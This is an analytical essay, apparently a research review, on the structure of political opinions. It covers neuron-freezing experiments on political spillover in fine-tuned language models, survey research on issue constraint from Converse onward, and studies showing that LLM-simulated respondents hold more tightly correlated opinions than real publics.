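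The left-leaning and right-leaning answers also differ in more than stance. In a published example about criminal justice, the left-leaning answer affirms that Black people are treated less fairly, while the right-leaning one warns against generalising. A neuron that distinguishes assertion from caution could score highly on every topic where the answers follow this pattern. To find such neurons, researchers could train pairs of models on opposite opinions about something unpolitical, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs, and calculate the same scores. Any "general political neuron" that also scored highly on that topic would not be specifically political.

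The patching results also have problems. There are almost seven times as many general neurons as topic-specific ones, so their broader effect could come partly from their number. Patching a random seventh of them would make the comparison fairer. The topic-specific lists can also include neurons that several topics share, because a neuron on five of the six lists counts as specific to each of the five. It is also unclear whether the activations patched in for each topic came from a model trained on that topic. If they did, a shift on every topic would be much less surprising.

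### Freezing the general neurons

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on right-leaning answers while keeping the weights of the general neurons fixed. They measured spillover as the root mean square shift in political lean, on a scale from −1 to 1, across the five topics not used in training. The table shows their results averaged over the six training topics.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Share of spillover remaining |
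|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 62% |

The study gives the average reduction as 20%, which matches the absolute fall of about 0.20 in three of the four models. As a share of the original spillover, the reduction is larger, between 33% and 40%. About two-thirds of the spillover remains, so it does not depend only on these neurons.

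Freezing general neurons reduced spillover in all 24 combinations of model and training topic, while freezing random neurons had little effect on average. The study also reports that the trained topic moved as much as it did without freezing. These results are better evidence that general neurons contribute to spillover than the lists are.

But freezing could have weakened the training as a whole without an obvious effect on the trained topic. Suppose a model gives right-wing answers 20% of the time on every topic, and training raises this to 99.9% on the trained topic and 65% on the others. If freezing halves both effects in log odds, the rates become 94% and 41%. The rate on the trained topic changes little because it was so close to its maximum, while the increase on the other topics falls by more than half. Measuring log odds, or training for fewer steps so that the rate on the trained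 topic stays well below its maximum, would show whether freezing separates the topics or only weakens the training.

When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on crime, freezing more neurons unexpectedly increased the spillover, from 0.43 with lists of the top 5% to 0.70 with lists of the top 25%. The study attributes this to less precise separation between the two types of neuron. However, the larger set includes every neuron in the smaller one, so the neurons that supposedly carry the spillover were still frozen. Other parts of the model may have learned the same shift, or results may vary a lot between training runs. When the same model was trained on race, freezing random neurons raised the spillover from 0.52 to 0.72, a change as large as the average effect of freezing the general neurons.

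### Separating a speaker from a direction

Researchers could test the speaker explanation directly by training two copies of a model on the same right-wing tax answers, with prompts that attribute the answers to a religious conservative in one copy and to a libertarian in the other. They would then ask both copies about abortion without naming a speaker. If the model infers a speaker, the religious-conservative copy should move to the right on abortion, and the libertarian copy should move less or move to the left. If taxes and abortion share a stance direction, both copies should move to the right by about the same amount.

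Fine-tuned models would also let researchers measure the angles between issues more directly. Using the same text for every training topic, they could subtract the left-trained copy's average activations from the right-trained copy's, then compare the resulting vectors across topics. These vectors would keep the signs that the neuron scores discard. Researchers could then remove the vectors' shared component while a fine-tuned model runs. If the spillover disappeared but the change on the trained topic remained, the model would have both a shared component and an issue-specific one. The shared component could still represent a type of speaker, so this experiment would also need the two sets of tax answers.

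## How tightly citizens' opinions hang together

Citizens' opinions on different issues are much more loosely connected than politicians' votes. In the United States the connections have become stronger since the early 2000s, but a single left-right scale still leaves out many opinions that people hold consistently. Language models learn from text by politicians, journalists and the public, so issues in their political representations could be connected as tightly as votes in Congress, as loosely as citizens' opinions, or somewhere in between.

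### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the national electorate from the same year. Both groups answered questions about four domestic issues (guaranteed jobs, federal aid to education, federal housing and fair employment practices, which meant protecting Black workers from discrimination) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military aid and isolationism). For every pair of issues, he calculated a coefficient that is 0 if positions on one don't help predict positions on the other, and 1 or −1 if they predict them perfectly. The table gives the averages, ignoring signs.

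| Average coefficient between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Among both candidates and voters, opinions within domestic policy or within foreign policy were more closely connected than opinions across the two. But candidates' positions on a domestic issue predicted their positions on a foreign one slightly better than voters' positions on one domestic issue predicted their positions on another.

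Some pairs of opinions were even correlated in opposite directions among voters and candidates. Candidates who supported federal aid to education tended to be internationalists (0.35), while voters who supported it leaned slightly towards isolationism (−0.17). Assuming that voters combined these positions as candidates did would have produced worse predictions than assuming no connection.

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups did not always answer the same questions. For example, interviewers asked the candidates about military aid but asked voters about keeping American soldiers abroad.

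### Where the connections come from

Converse thought that logic accounts for few of the connections between people's political opinions. Nobody can want the government to spend more, tax less and reduce its deficit without contradiction, yet the Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be the most insistent on tax cuts.

Thinking about several issues together can make opinions more consistent. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody pointed out the relations, but when the students answered the same questions a week later, their answers contradicted one another less.

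Converse considered social sources more important. People in similar positions in society often have similar interests, which lead them to similar combinations of opinions. They also adopt whole sets of opinions from politicians and writers. He distinguished knowing which ideas go together from knowing why. He expected a very large majority of Americans to know that communists were supposed to be atheists, but few to be able to explain the connection. A language model could likewise learn from text that two positions occur together without learning any argument that links them.

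If people have to learn these packages, those who follow politics closely should have the most constrained opinions. They are also the most visible part of the public. Converse estimated that the most politically sophisticated 6% of the electorate made up more than 15% of the audience at a typical rally. People who write about politics are probably unrepresentative in a similar way, and if so, the opinions in a language model's training data are more tightly connected than those of the electorate.

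### Answers that changed between interviews

Converse also used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions several times over four years. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. He inferred a figure of about 18 in 20 for members of Congress from their votes, because he had no repeated interviews with them.

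Converse also found that answers from the first interview predicted those from the third, four years later, just as well as answers from the second did. This is odd because if people gradually change their minds, their answers should differ more after four years than after two. For instance, a correlation of 0.3 over two years would fall to 0.09 over four if the same kind of change happened again in the second half.

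His explanation was that some people have fixed opinions on an issue and everyone else answers at random. Suppose 30% of people have fixed opinions and the other 70% in effect flip a coin each time. Half of the coin-flippers will happen to repeat their answer, so 65% of people (30% + 35%), or 13 in 20, will take the same side in any two interviews, however far apart the interviews are.

This model fitted the data almost perfectly for one question, whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. It fitted other issues less well, and Converse assumed that a small group had really changed their minds on those.

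Random answers also limit constraint, because a person's other opinions cannot predict them. The low figures for the public in the 1958 comparison could therefore mean that people combined their opinions in unusual ways, or that many had no real opinions. Converse favoured the second explanation.

### Poor questions or missing opinions

Other researchers blamed the survey questions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that ambiguous questions can make stable opinions look unstable, since people may interpret the same wording differently each time. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tried to reduce this error by averaging answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the economy or moral issues.

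Suppose each answer is a person's real opinion plus a random error, and the two have the same variance. If the same people answer one such question twice, their answers will correlate at 0.5. An average of four questions has a quarter of the error variance, so two such averages from the same people will correlate at 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that averaging made opinions look much more stable, and that with enough questions they became nearly as stable as party identification.

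Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, found the same effect in American and British surveys. In a US panel interviewed in 1972 and 1976, the correlation between people's economic positions in the two years was 0.43 on average with a single question and 0.61 with four. However, they point out that averaging reduces random variation whether it comes from people inventing their answers or from ambiguous questions, so the increase in stability doesn't show which of the two made single answers unstable.

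Direct estimates of question quality suggest that poor questions are not the whole explanation. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes, on average, 76% of the variation in answers to people's actual positions and 23% to random error. If nobody changed their mind, questions of this quality would produce a correlation of about 0.76 between two interviews, well above 0.43. The comparison is rough because the surveys and questions differ.

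Freeder and colleagues tested whether the stability of people's opinions depends on knowing what goes with what. They counted a respondent as knowing this about an issue if the respondent placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews. The table shows how strongly people's positions correlated between interviews, averaged over six comparisons that each used four economic questions.

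| Issues on which a respondent placed the parties or candidates correctly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between interviews | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Everyone answered the same questions, so if ambiguous wording were the main problem, the people in the last column should also have given unstable answers. General political knowledge mattered less, since the correlation was only about 0.3 higher in the most knowledgeable fifth of respondents than in the least knowledgeable fifth.

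The pattern also appeared within individuals. The same person was more likely to stay on one side of an issue if she knew where the parties stood on it, so the pattern can't be due only to some people being older, more attentive or more partisan than others. The effect was about twice as large on issues where she had initially agreed with her own party.

The correlations may overstate the difference between groups. People who knew the parties' positions also differed more from one another in their opinions, which raises a correlation even if everyone's answers change by the same amount. But Freeder and colleagues got similar results when they directly measured how much people's answers changed.

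The direction of causation is unclear. People may adopt their party's position once they know it, or people who already care about an issue may find out where the parties stand. But even respondents who could not say where the parties stood had moderately stable opinions on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools.

Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. One recent result fits the measurement-error account better. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used repeated surveys of real people to check simulated ones, and found that weaker partisans repeated their answers as reliably as stronger partisans did. Both findings could be right, because weak partisans may still know where the parties stand.

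### Stable opinions outside ideology

An opinion can be stable without following from a person's ideology. Lauderdale and colleagues interviewed the same people twice and divided the variation in their answers into three parts. A single left-right dimension accounted for about one-seventh of the variation. Stable opinions that this dimension did not predict made up about three-sevenths, and changes between the two interviews made up the other three-sevenths.

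On this estimate, instability is a large part of what surveys measure, but it isn't the main reason ideology explains so little. Even within the stable part, the left-right dimension explained only a quarter of the variation. Adding a second dimension raised this to about two-fifths.

Under the one-factor model, if ideology explains one-seventh of the variation on every issue, answers on any two issues should correlate at about 0.14. Without the instability, the correlation would be 1/7 ÷ 4/7, or 0.25. Better measurement would therefore show a stronger but still fairly weak connection between issues.

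As Converse would have expected, ideology explained almost twice as much of the variation among people with high political knowledge as among those with low knowledge. The averages don't show this difference.

### Middling views or mixed views

In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016), David Broockman argued that many citizens who look moderate on a left-right scale hold strongly liberal opinions on some issues and strongly conservative ones on others. For example, a voter might want both higher taxes on the rich and a ban on abortion.

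Freeder and colleagues found that people who did not know the parties' positions gave more varied, often extreme answers to individual questions than people who did, but their averages over several questions varied less. People with strong opinions that mix left and right would produce this pattern, but so would people who choose extreme answers at random. Only repeated interviews can tell the two groups apart.

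In *Moderates* (2023), by contrast, Anthony Fowler and five colleagues concluded that most people who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers do hold views near the middle of a single left-right dimension. They estimated whether each respondent's answers fitted that dimension, reflected opinions that did not fit it, or came from someone who was not paying attention.

Part of the difficulty is that many survey questions offer only two answers. A voter who wants a minimum wage of $12 will support raising it to $10 and oppose raising it to $15, so she gives one liberal and one conservative answer although her view is moderate and consistent. Another voter may want a $20 minimum wage and a complete ban on abortion. If a survey asks only about a $15 minimum wage and a 15-week limit on abortion, the two voters may be hard to tell apart. To distinguish them, the survey would need to include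 both mild and extreme proposals on each issue.

### Economic and social opinions

Many political scientists conclude that describing citizens' opinions takes at least two dimensions. In *The Nature of Political Ideology in the Contemporary Electorate* (2009), Shawn Treier and Sunshine Hillygus separated economic from social preferences and found that many Americans were liberal on one and conservative on the other. These people often called themselves moderate or said they didn't know where they stood. A researcher who relied on the label "moderate" would wrongly conclude that they had no strong opinions on either dimension.

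In *Understanding the Determinants of Political Ideology* (2014), Stanley Feldman and Christopher Johnston argued that describing Americans' opinions on domestic policy takes at least two dimensions, economic and social. They also found that the personal characteristics that predict economic opinions differ greatly from those that predict social ones. This is stronger evidence for two dimensions than a good statistical fit alone, because arbitrarily splitting a single dimension should not produce halves with different causes.

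Cultural and economic conservatism don't go together everywhere. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (2019), Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto examined surveys from 99 countries and found that culturally conservative people were more often left-wing than right-wing on economics. Malka and colleagues describe this as a contrast between protection and freedom, where some people want the state to protect both traditional culture and economic security, while others want more freedom in both areas.

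In a country with this pattern, a principal component analysis would still find one main dimension of opinion, but it would run from protection to freedom instead of from left to right. Poland's Law and Justice party would be near one end, although it falls between the extremes on a scale that averages economic and cultural positions. A single dimension can therefore describe a public's opinions fairly well without being the left-right axis. If a language model's main political direction runs from left to right in every language, that would suggest it has learned the pattern of American or party politics rather than how opinions are organized in each public.

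### Foreign policy and race

Foreign-policy opinions have some structure of their own. In Converse's public sample, opinions on two foreign issues were about twice as closely connected as opinions on a foreign and a domestic issue. *How Are Foreign Policy Attitudes Structured?* (Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley, 1987) proposed an explanation. In its model, opinions about particular policies follow from general attitudes such as militarism and isolationism, which in turn follow from values, such as beliefs about whether war is moral. People could therefore have consistent opinions on foreign policy without connecting them to taxes or abortion. This might partly explain why political framings moved language models' answers less on the diplomatic axis than on the others.

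Voters' opinions on race also had little connection to party in 1958. The coefficient between opinions on fair employment practices and party preference was −0.04 among voters, compared with 0.34 among candidates. But voters who supported fair employment practices tended to support some economic policies too, including guaranteed jobs (0.34) and federal aid to education (0.29).

Answers to questions about race were also among the most stable in Converse's repeated interviews, with those on school desegregation and fair employment at the top. He thought this was because most people have feelings about visible social groups, even if they have never thought about the proper role of government. A policy that clearly helps or harms such a group gives them an easy way to take a side.

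Opinions on other identity issues could work in the same way. A person's views on immigration and affirmative action might agree because both reflect how she feels about ethnic minorities, rather than a general ideology. In a language model, a shared direction for identity issues could similarly represent attitudes to particular groups. Researchers could check this by comparing statements that mention different groups but have the same policy and political slant.

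### Have opinions become more aligned?

Researchers have disagreed about trends in constraint since the 1970s. Surveys after 1960 seemed to show that Americans' opinions had become more closely connected. According to Rapoport, George Bishop and colleagues objected in 1977 that the survey organisation had produced the increase by changing the wording of its questions. The share of people who discussed politics without mentioning ideology or issues was also almost the same in 1968 as in 1956.

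In *Partisans without Constraint* (2008), Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman used questions repeated from 1972 to 2004 to measure how strongly opinions on different issues correlate with party and with one another. The correlation with party rose substantially, but the correlation between issues hardly changed, except among strong partisans, richer people and people who knew more about politics, whose opinions became more consistent.

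This can happen if people change parties instead of opinions. Suppose a quarter of voters are liberal on both taxes and abortion, a quarter are conservative on both, and the rest are evenly split between the two mixed combinations. The correlation between the two issues is then 0. If voters choose their party at random, party is also uncorrelated with each issue. If all the consistent liberals then become Democrats and all the consistent conservatives become Republicans, while each mixed group stays evenly divided between the parties, party correlates at 0.5 with each issue. The correlation between the issues is still 0 because nobody has changed an opinion.

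For this reason, a probe that predicts party from a text on any subject can't show that people now connect those subjects in their minds. It may only be detecting that each party's supporters now hold more distinctive opinions on each subject.

Later studies found that opinions themselves had become more aligned. In *Issue Alignment and Partisanship in the American Public* (2021), Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy extended the analysis to 2016 and found that correlations between issues rose markedly after 2004. In *Constrained Citizens?* (2022), Christopher Hare concluded that a single left-right dimension came to organise more of Americans' opinions between 1980 and 2016. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Baldassarri and Gelman, whose data ended just as the sharper increase began.

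One plausible cause is that the parties' positions became clearer. British data from the 1990s suggest that this process can reverse. Freeder and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the British public had at least moderately stable economic opinions in the mid-1990s, but only about 40% did by the end of the decade, as the differences between the parties shrank. The share who placed the parties correctly on all four economic issues fell from 40% in the 1992–97 panel to 24% in the 1997–2001 panel. The stability estimates don't measure constraint, but unstable answers limit how closely opinions on different issues can correlate.

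In the experiments by Coppock and Green, changing people's minds on one issue hardly changed their views on another. The rise in alignment is not evidence that it would do so now.

Because of this trend, the date of a language model's training data also matters. Text from the 1970s and text from the 2020s contain different combinations of opinions, and a model trained on both may have learned a mixture that matches neither period.

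### American opinions in 2026

The most recent data come from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which recorded the positions of 7,434 Americans on 20 controversial issues. When the researchers coded every issue from liberal to conservative, all the correlations between issues were positive, which was not true in Converse's sample of voters. But some issues were closer to the left-right axis than others, and labour unions and the death penalty were nearly at right angles to it.

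Most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, but this doesn't establish that constraint is weak. Each person answered only four questions, and mixed answers would be common even with a strong left-right scale. Suppose everyone is a liberal or a conservative and has an 80% chance of taking their own side's position on each question. The chance that all four of a person's answers fall on the same side is 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴, or about 41%, so about 59% of people would give mixed answers.

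Asking each person so few questions also affects the more striking result, that the second principal component held almost as much variation as the first. Each person's row of data has four answers and 16 blanks, which analysts commonly fill with average answers. This makes the issues look less correlated than they are, because each person has at least one blank for most pairs of issues.

The table shows how much difference this makes if every pair of issues has a true correlation of 0.3.

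| Share of the total variation | First component | Each other component |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers all 20 questions | 33.5% | 3.5% |
| Everyone answers four, and averages fill the blanks | 9.5% | 4.8% |

The first component is almost ten times as large as any other when the answers are complete, but only twice as large when some are blank, even though people's opinions are the same. With blanks, a modest second dimension, such as a division between economic and social issues, could look almost as large as the first. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence that Americans' opinions have two equally important dimensions.

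The pairwise correlations are a better guide, because researchers can calculate each one from only the people who answered both questions. About 235 people answered each pair in this survey, so each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.13. That is too imprecise to compare individual pairs of issues, but averages over many pairs would be much more precise. Only 15% of participants were moderates, because the researchers recruited by political affiliation. Having so few moderates may make opinions look more aligned than they are in the population.

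## Models' answers compared with citizens' answers

Researchers can ask a language model to answer a survey as hundreds of different people and then measure constraint in the simulated public. In the comparisons below, simulated answers are more strongly correlated across issues than real ones. Models tend to give the typical answer for each kind of person, and that alone can make opinions on unrelated issues look connected. The stronger correlations therefore do not show that models represent political issues along one direction.

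### Angles and correlations

The angle between two directions is a property of a model's activation space. Constraint is a correlation across a population, so it also depends on who is in the population. Suppose a model represents positions on taxes and abortion along two perpendicular directions, with right-wing positions at 1 and left-wing positions at −1. The table shows two sets of 100 personas that a researcher might ask the model to adopt.

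| Position on taxes | Position on abortion | Personas in public A | Personas in public B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 45 | 25 |
| right | left | 5 | 25 |
| left | right | 5 | 25 |
| left | left | 45 | 25 |
| **Correlation between the issues** | | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Cosine similarity of the directions** | | 0 | 0 |

In both publics, positions on each issue have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In public A, 90 personas take the same side on both issues and 10 take opposite sides, so the covariance and the correlation are both (90 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.8. A principal component analysis of public A's opinions would find a left-right component that accounts for 90% of the variation. Opinion in public A is therefore close to one-dimensional, even though the model keeps the two issues completely separate.

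In general, if *u* and *v* are the directions for two issues and a persona's opinion is the projection of its activation onto each, the correlation is the weighted cosine similarity described earlier, calculated across personas instead of statements:

correlation = (*u* · Σ*v*) ÷ √((*u* · Σ*u*) × (*v* · Σ*v*))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each number varies across personas and how the numbers vary together. Without Σ, the formula is the ordinary cosine similarity. The two measures are therefore equal if activations vary equally and independently in every dimension, but real activations don't vary this way.

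Similar directions can also produce uncorrelated opinions. In the toy model from the first section, the directions for taxes (3, 1) and abortion (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the two activation numbers each have a variance of 1 and their correlation across personas is −0.6, the covariance between the two opinions is 6 − 0.6 × 10 = 0.

A study of simulated respondents and a measurement of angles therefore can't replace each other. Researchers could do both at once by recording an open model's activations while it answers as each persona. This would show how much of the constraint in its answers comes from the angles and how much from the mix of personas.

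### More constrained than real publics

Early studies of simulated respondents, such as Argyle and colleagues' 2023 study, mostly compared a model's answers to individual questions with those of real groups. Later studies, several of which Bang and colleagues review, examined how answers to different questions related to one another. Ma and Powell found in 2025 that models predicted fairly well which attitudes go together in the aggregate. Williams and colleagues found in 2026 that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. Yuanming Shi and Andreas Haupt found that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlated too strongly.

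Bang and colleagues tested whether simulated Americans show the weak constraint that Converse described. They used three surveys. In the first, 622 people recruited online answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they took 856 respondents and 12 questions on subjects including redistribution, guns and abortion. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas. The researchers gave each model a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and asked it to answer as that person.

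The table gives each result as a multiple of the human value. For comparison, the correlations in two separate samples of real people differed by at most 8%.

| Model and survey | Average correlation between issues in different domains | Share of variation explained by party | Spread of answers within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first survey | 1.73 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
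| Qwen3.8-27B, federal spending | 1.58 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-26B, first survey | 2.80 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-4-26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4-26B, federal spending | 2.04 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, first survey | 4.65 | 7.56 | 0.41 |

Simulated opinions were more constrained in every case. The gap is similar in size to the one between politicians and voters in Converse's data, where candidates' average coefficients were a little over twice the public's, although the comparison is rough because he used different questions and a different coefficient. Correlations within a domain, such as between two questions on climate, were also too high, but by a smaller factor of 1.2 to 2.4. The simulated publics therefore separate economic, social and other issues less clearly than real publics do.

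GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme results, but it answered all the questions for a persona at once, while the other two models answered each question separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its answers more consistent, so the comparison between models is not quite fair.

A larger study found the same pattern in Europe. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, took 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each person's attributes, including personal values, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the person's own answers.

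They summarised the correlations with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions a set of answers has. Calculated from correlations, it is:

participation ratio = number of questions ÷ (1 + (number of questions − 1) × average squared correlation)

This measure is 15 if the 15 questions are unrelated and 1 if they all correlate perfectly. It was 9.67 for the real respondents, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. By this formula, the typical correlation between two questions was about 0.20 among real people, 0.38 in Gemini's answers and 0.36 in GPT-5-mini's. The models' correlations were thus nearly twice as strong as those of real people, a difference near the lower end of the range in the American surveys.

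A single underlying scale would also give a participation ratio of about 5 if it made every pair of questions correlate at 0.38, so a score of 5 does not mean that the models' answers reflect five ideologies. The analysis also pooled the 28 countries, so some of the correlation in both real and simulated answers may come from differences between countries.

### The same pattern in a workplace survey

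Simulated answers are also too consistent on subjects without a left-right divide. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees with 68 questions about work performance, engagement at work and attitudes to organisational change. They asked 37 language models to answer as 100 of these employees, based on details such as age, education, job role and sector.

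Their bifactor analysis divides what the answers have in common in much the same way as the split into shared and issue-specific components:

answer = loading × general factor + loading × specific factor + remainder

The general factor affects all the questions in a questionnaire, and each specific factor affects only one group of them. If every question has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.3 on its specific factor, the general factor accounts for 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.3²), or 80%, of the common variation. On each of the four questionnaires, the general factor's average share across models was 8 to 12 percentage points higher than its share in the real employees' answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe this as a shift towards "a single evaluative axis".

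Another test checks whether answers distinguish related concepts, such as energy at work and dedication to it. Among the human answers, 4 of 12 pairs of concepts were too closely related to count as distinct by a common rule of thumb. Among the models' answers, about two-thirds of the pairs were too closely related, on average.

These results come from models that saw all 68 questions at once, so the same caution applies as for GPT-6.1-Sol. The researchers also suggest that a model may reduce a detailed profile to one overall impression, such as "hardworking", and base every answer on it. Simplifying people in this way could raise political constraint even if the model had no general left-right direction.

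### Typical answers and missing individuals

A model can create too much constraint even when its positions for the average Democrat and the average Republican are exactly right. Suppose each party has half the population, and party membership shifts people's positions on two issues by 0.4, to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans. The rest of each position is a stable personal opinion with a variance of 0.84, unrelated to the person's other opinions. Each position then has a total variance of 1, and the two issues correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The table compares this public with two simulations of it.

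| | Correlation between the two issues | Correlation between two interviews with the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Real public | 0.16 | 1 |
| Each persona gives its party's average answer | 1 | 1 |
| Party averages plus new random noise each time | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The simulation in the second row has the right difference between the parties but leaves out everything else that distinguishes people, so anyone's position on one issue perfectly predicts their position on the other. Adding random noise in the third row brings the correlation back to 0.16, but only because the simulated people now give different answers every time they are asked.

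Real models showed a similar pattern in the European study, where the persona accounted for much more of the variation in simulated answers than in real ones. As a share of the total variance in the real answers, the variation explained by the persona was 62% for Gemini, 47% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for the people themselves. The models' answers also correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer expected for each profile, while real people's answers correlated at only 0.44. Yet the models poorly predicted the answers of the particular person each persona was based on, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.26.

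Suchecki and Florès found that personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about seven-tenths of GPT-5-mini's, but only about a third of the real respondents'. If a model uses the same value to answer questions about immigration and redistribution, the two answers will correlate. But the models tended to rely on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question, and when the researchers withheld the most important attribute, the second most important replaced it for 13 of the 15 questions. This looks more like a set of simple rules than a single left-right score.

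Exaggerated party differences also contributed to the excess correlation between domains in the American surveys. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match the real distribution within each party, the correlation in the first survey fell from 1.73 to 1.21 times the human level for Qwen, and from 2.80 to 2.03 for Gemma. Some of Qwen's improvement may reflect noise, because after the adjustment its answers were about half as consistent between two interviews as real people's.

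Party averages also explain little of the constraint among real people. The researchers simulated a public without a language model by drawing each answer at random from the real answers of Democrats, independents or Republicans. The average correlation between domains was 0.49 times the human value. When they ignored party, it was still 0.37 times the human value, because they averaged the absolute values of the correlations, and chance keeps that average above zero. Much of the connection between people's opinions in this survey therefore exists within parties, and a simulation that treats party as the main fact about a person will get those connections wrong.

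The usual ways to make personas more diverse also made their answers inconsistent, the problem in the table's third row. Bang and colleagues tried longer life stories, instructions to avoid party stereotypes, and a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. These made Qwen's correlations more realistic, but its consistency between two interviews was at best 59% of the human level. Its personas switched sides on an issue in 15% to 18% of cases, even though nothing had happened between the interviews, compared with 8.1% for real respondents over ten days.

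### What loosens the connections

Bang and colleagues then gave each persona stable opinions of its own. They randomly assigned it a level of interest in politics and ratings of how important it considered six values, such as tradition and security. They also randomly set how its positions on issues differed from those of people with similar politics. One persona, a strong Democrat who rarely followed politics, was somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. Following Converse, they made personas with less interest in politics differ from similar people more often.

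The researchers made these additions, adjusted the answers to match real party results and made them less random. Qwen's correlations between domains were then 1.10 times the human level. Two interviews with the same persona agreed almost as well as two interviews with a real person. Gemma also improved, but its correlations were still 1.30 times the human level. Both models can therefore combine left-wing and right-wing positions when the prompt describes such a combination.

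Describing a persona's unusual opinions on some issues did not loosen the correlations between the models' answers on other issues. In one test with Qwen, the prompt described deviations on climate, financial regulation and infrastructure, but not on veterans' care or taxes. Correlations involving the two omitted issues were 1.53 times the human level, almost the same as the 1.55 when the prompt described no deviations. When the prompt covered all five issues, the figure fell to 1.21. Qwen seems to treat an unusual opinion on one issue as an exception and give the typical answer for the persona's party and ideology on everything else. Many voters would do the same, but real voters also have exceptions that the prompt doesn't mention.

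A comparison with one-dimensional personas is more direct evidence about the number of dimensions. Each of these personas had a single ideology score, drawn from around its party's average, and no opinions on particular issues. The researchers measured the distance between the simulated and real tables of correlations. For comparison, the distance between two samples of real people was 1.10. When the personas answered nearly as consistently as people do, the distance fell from 2.30 with one ideology score to 1.65 with issue-specific deviations for Qwen, and from 2.38 to 1.70 for Gemma. Moving people along a left-right scale therefore isn't enough to reproduce American opinion. However, the prompts supplied the additional dimensions, so this result is about the structure of citizens' opinions.

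### Economic personas that change social answers

Researchers can also give a model a viewpoint on one subject and see whether its answers change on others, instead of simulating a whole public. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* tested this on seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. It assigned each model personas that were left-wing or right-wing on economics alone, or libertarian or authoritarian on social questions alone, at three levels of intensity. The 8values quiz then scored the answers from 0 to 100 on each axis.

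Prompts about one axis also moved the models on others. Most answers were either economically left and socially progressive or economically right and socially traditional. Few combined left-wing economics with traditional social views, or right-wing economics with progressive ones. For Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max, the most radical left-wing economic persona moved the economic score less than a milder one did, while the social score kept changing.

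Some of this coupling comes from the prompts. For example, the most authoritarian persona "sees human nature as dangerous, sinful, and weak". The word "sinful" has religious connotations, so it is likely to change a model's answers to questions about tradition. The economic personas may contain similar cues.

A follow-up experiment gave seven models four personas, each combining a left-wing or right-wing economic position with a libertarian or authoritarian position on government. The personas didn't mention tradition or progress, but each model's score on that scale still varied by 32 to 62 points across them, compared with 50 to 83 points on economics. With the authoritarian right-wing persona, all seven models scored between 20 and 39, on the traditional side. With the other three personas, every model scored above 60, on the progressive side.

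A single left-right scale would not quite produce the last result. On such a scale, personas that are right-wing on one axis and left-wing on the other should score roughly midway between the consistently left-wing and consistently right-wing personas. Instead, an authoritarian view of government went with traditional values only when the persona was also economically right-wing. The models may have responded to a familiar conservative combination of views, which would be closer to Converse's packages than to a sum of separate leanings.

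Another follow-up asked the models for economic and social positions together, in both consistent and mixed combinations. All seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to their targets for the consistent combinations than for the mixed ones, which suggests that the two axes are linked in their answers. The axes are not identical, however. If the answers depended on a single left-right position, the four personas would lie roughly along a line, and the quadrilateral connecting them would have almost no area. It covered 11% to 33% of the full square.

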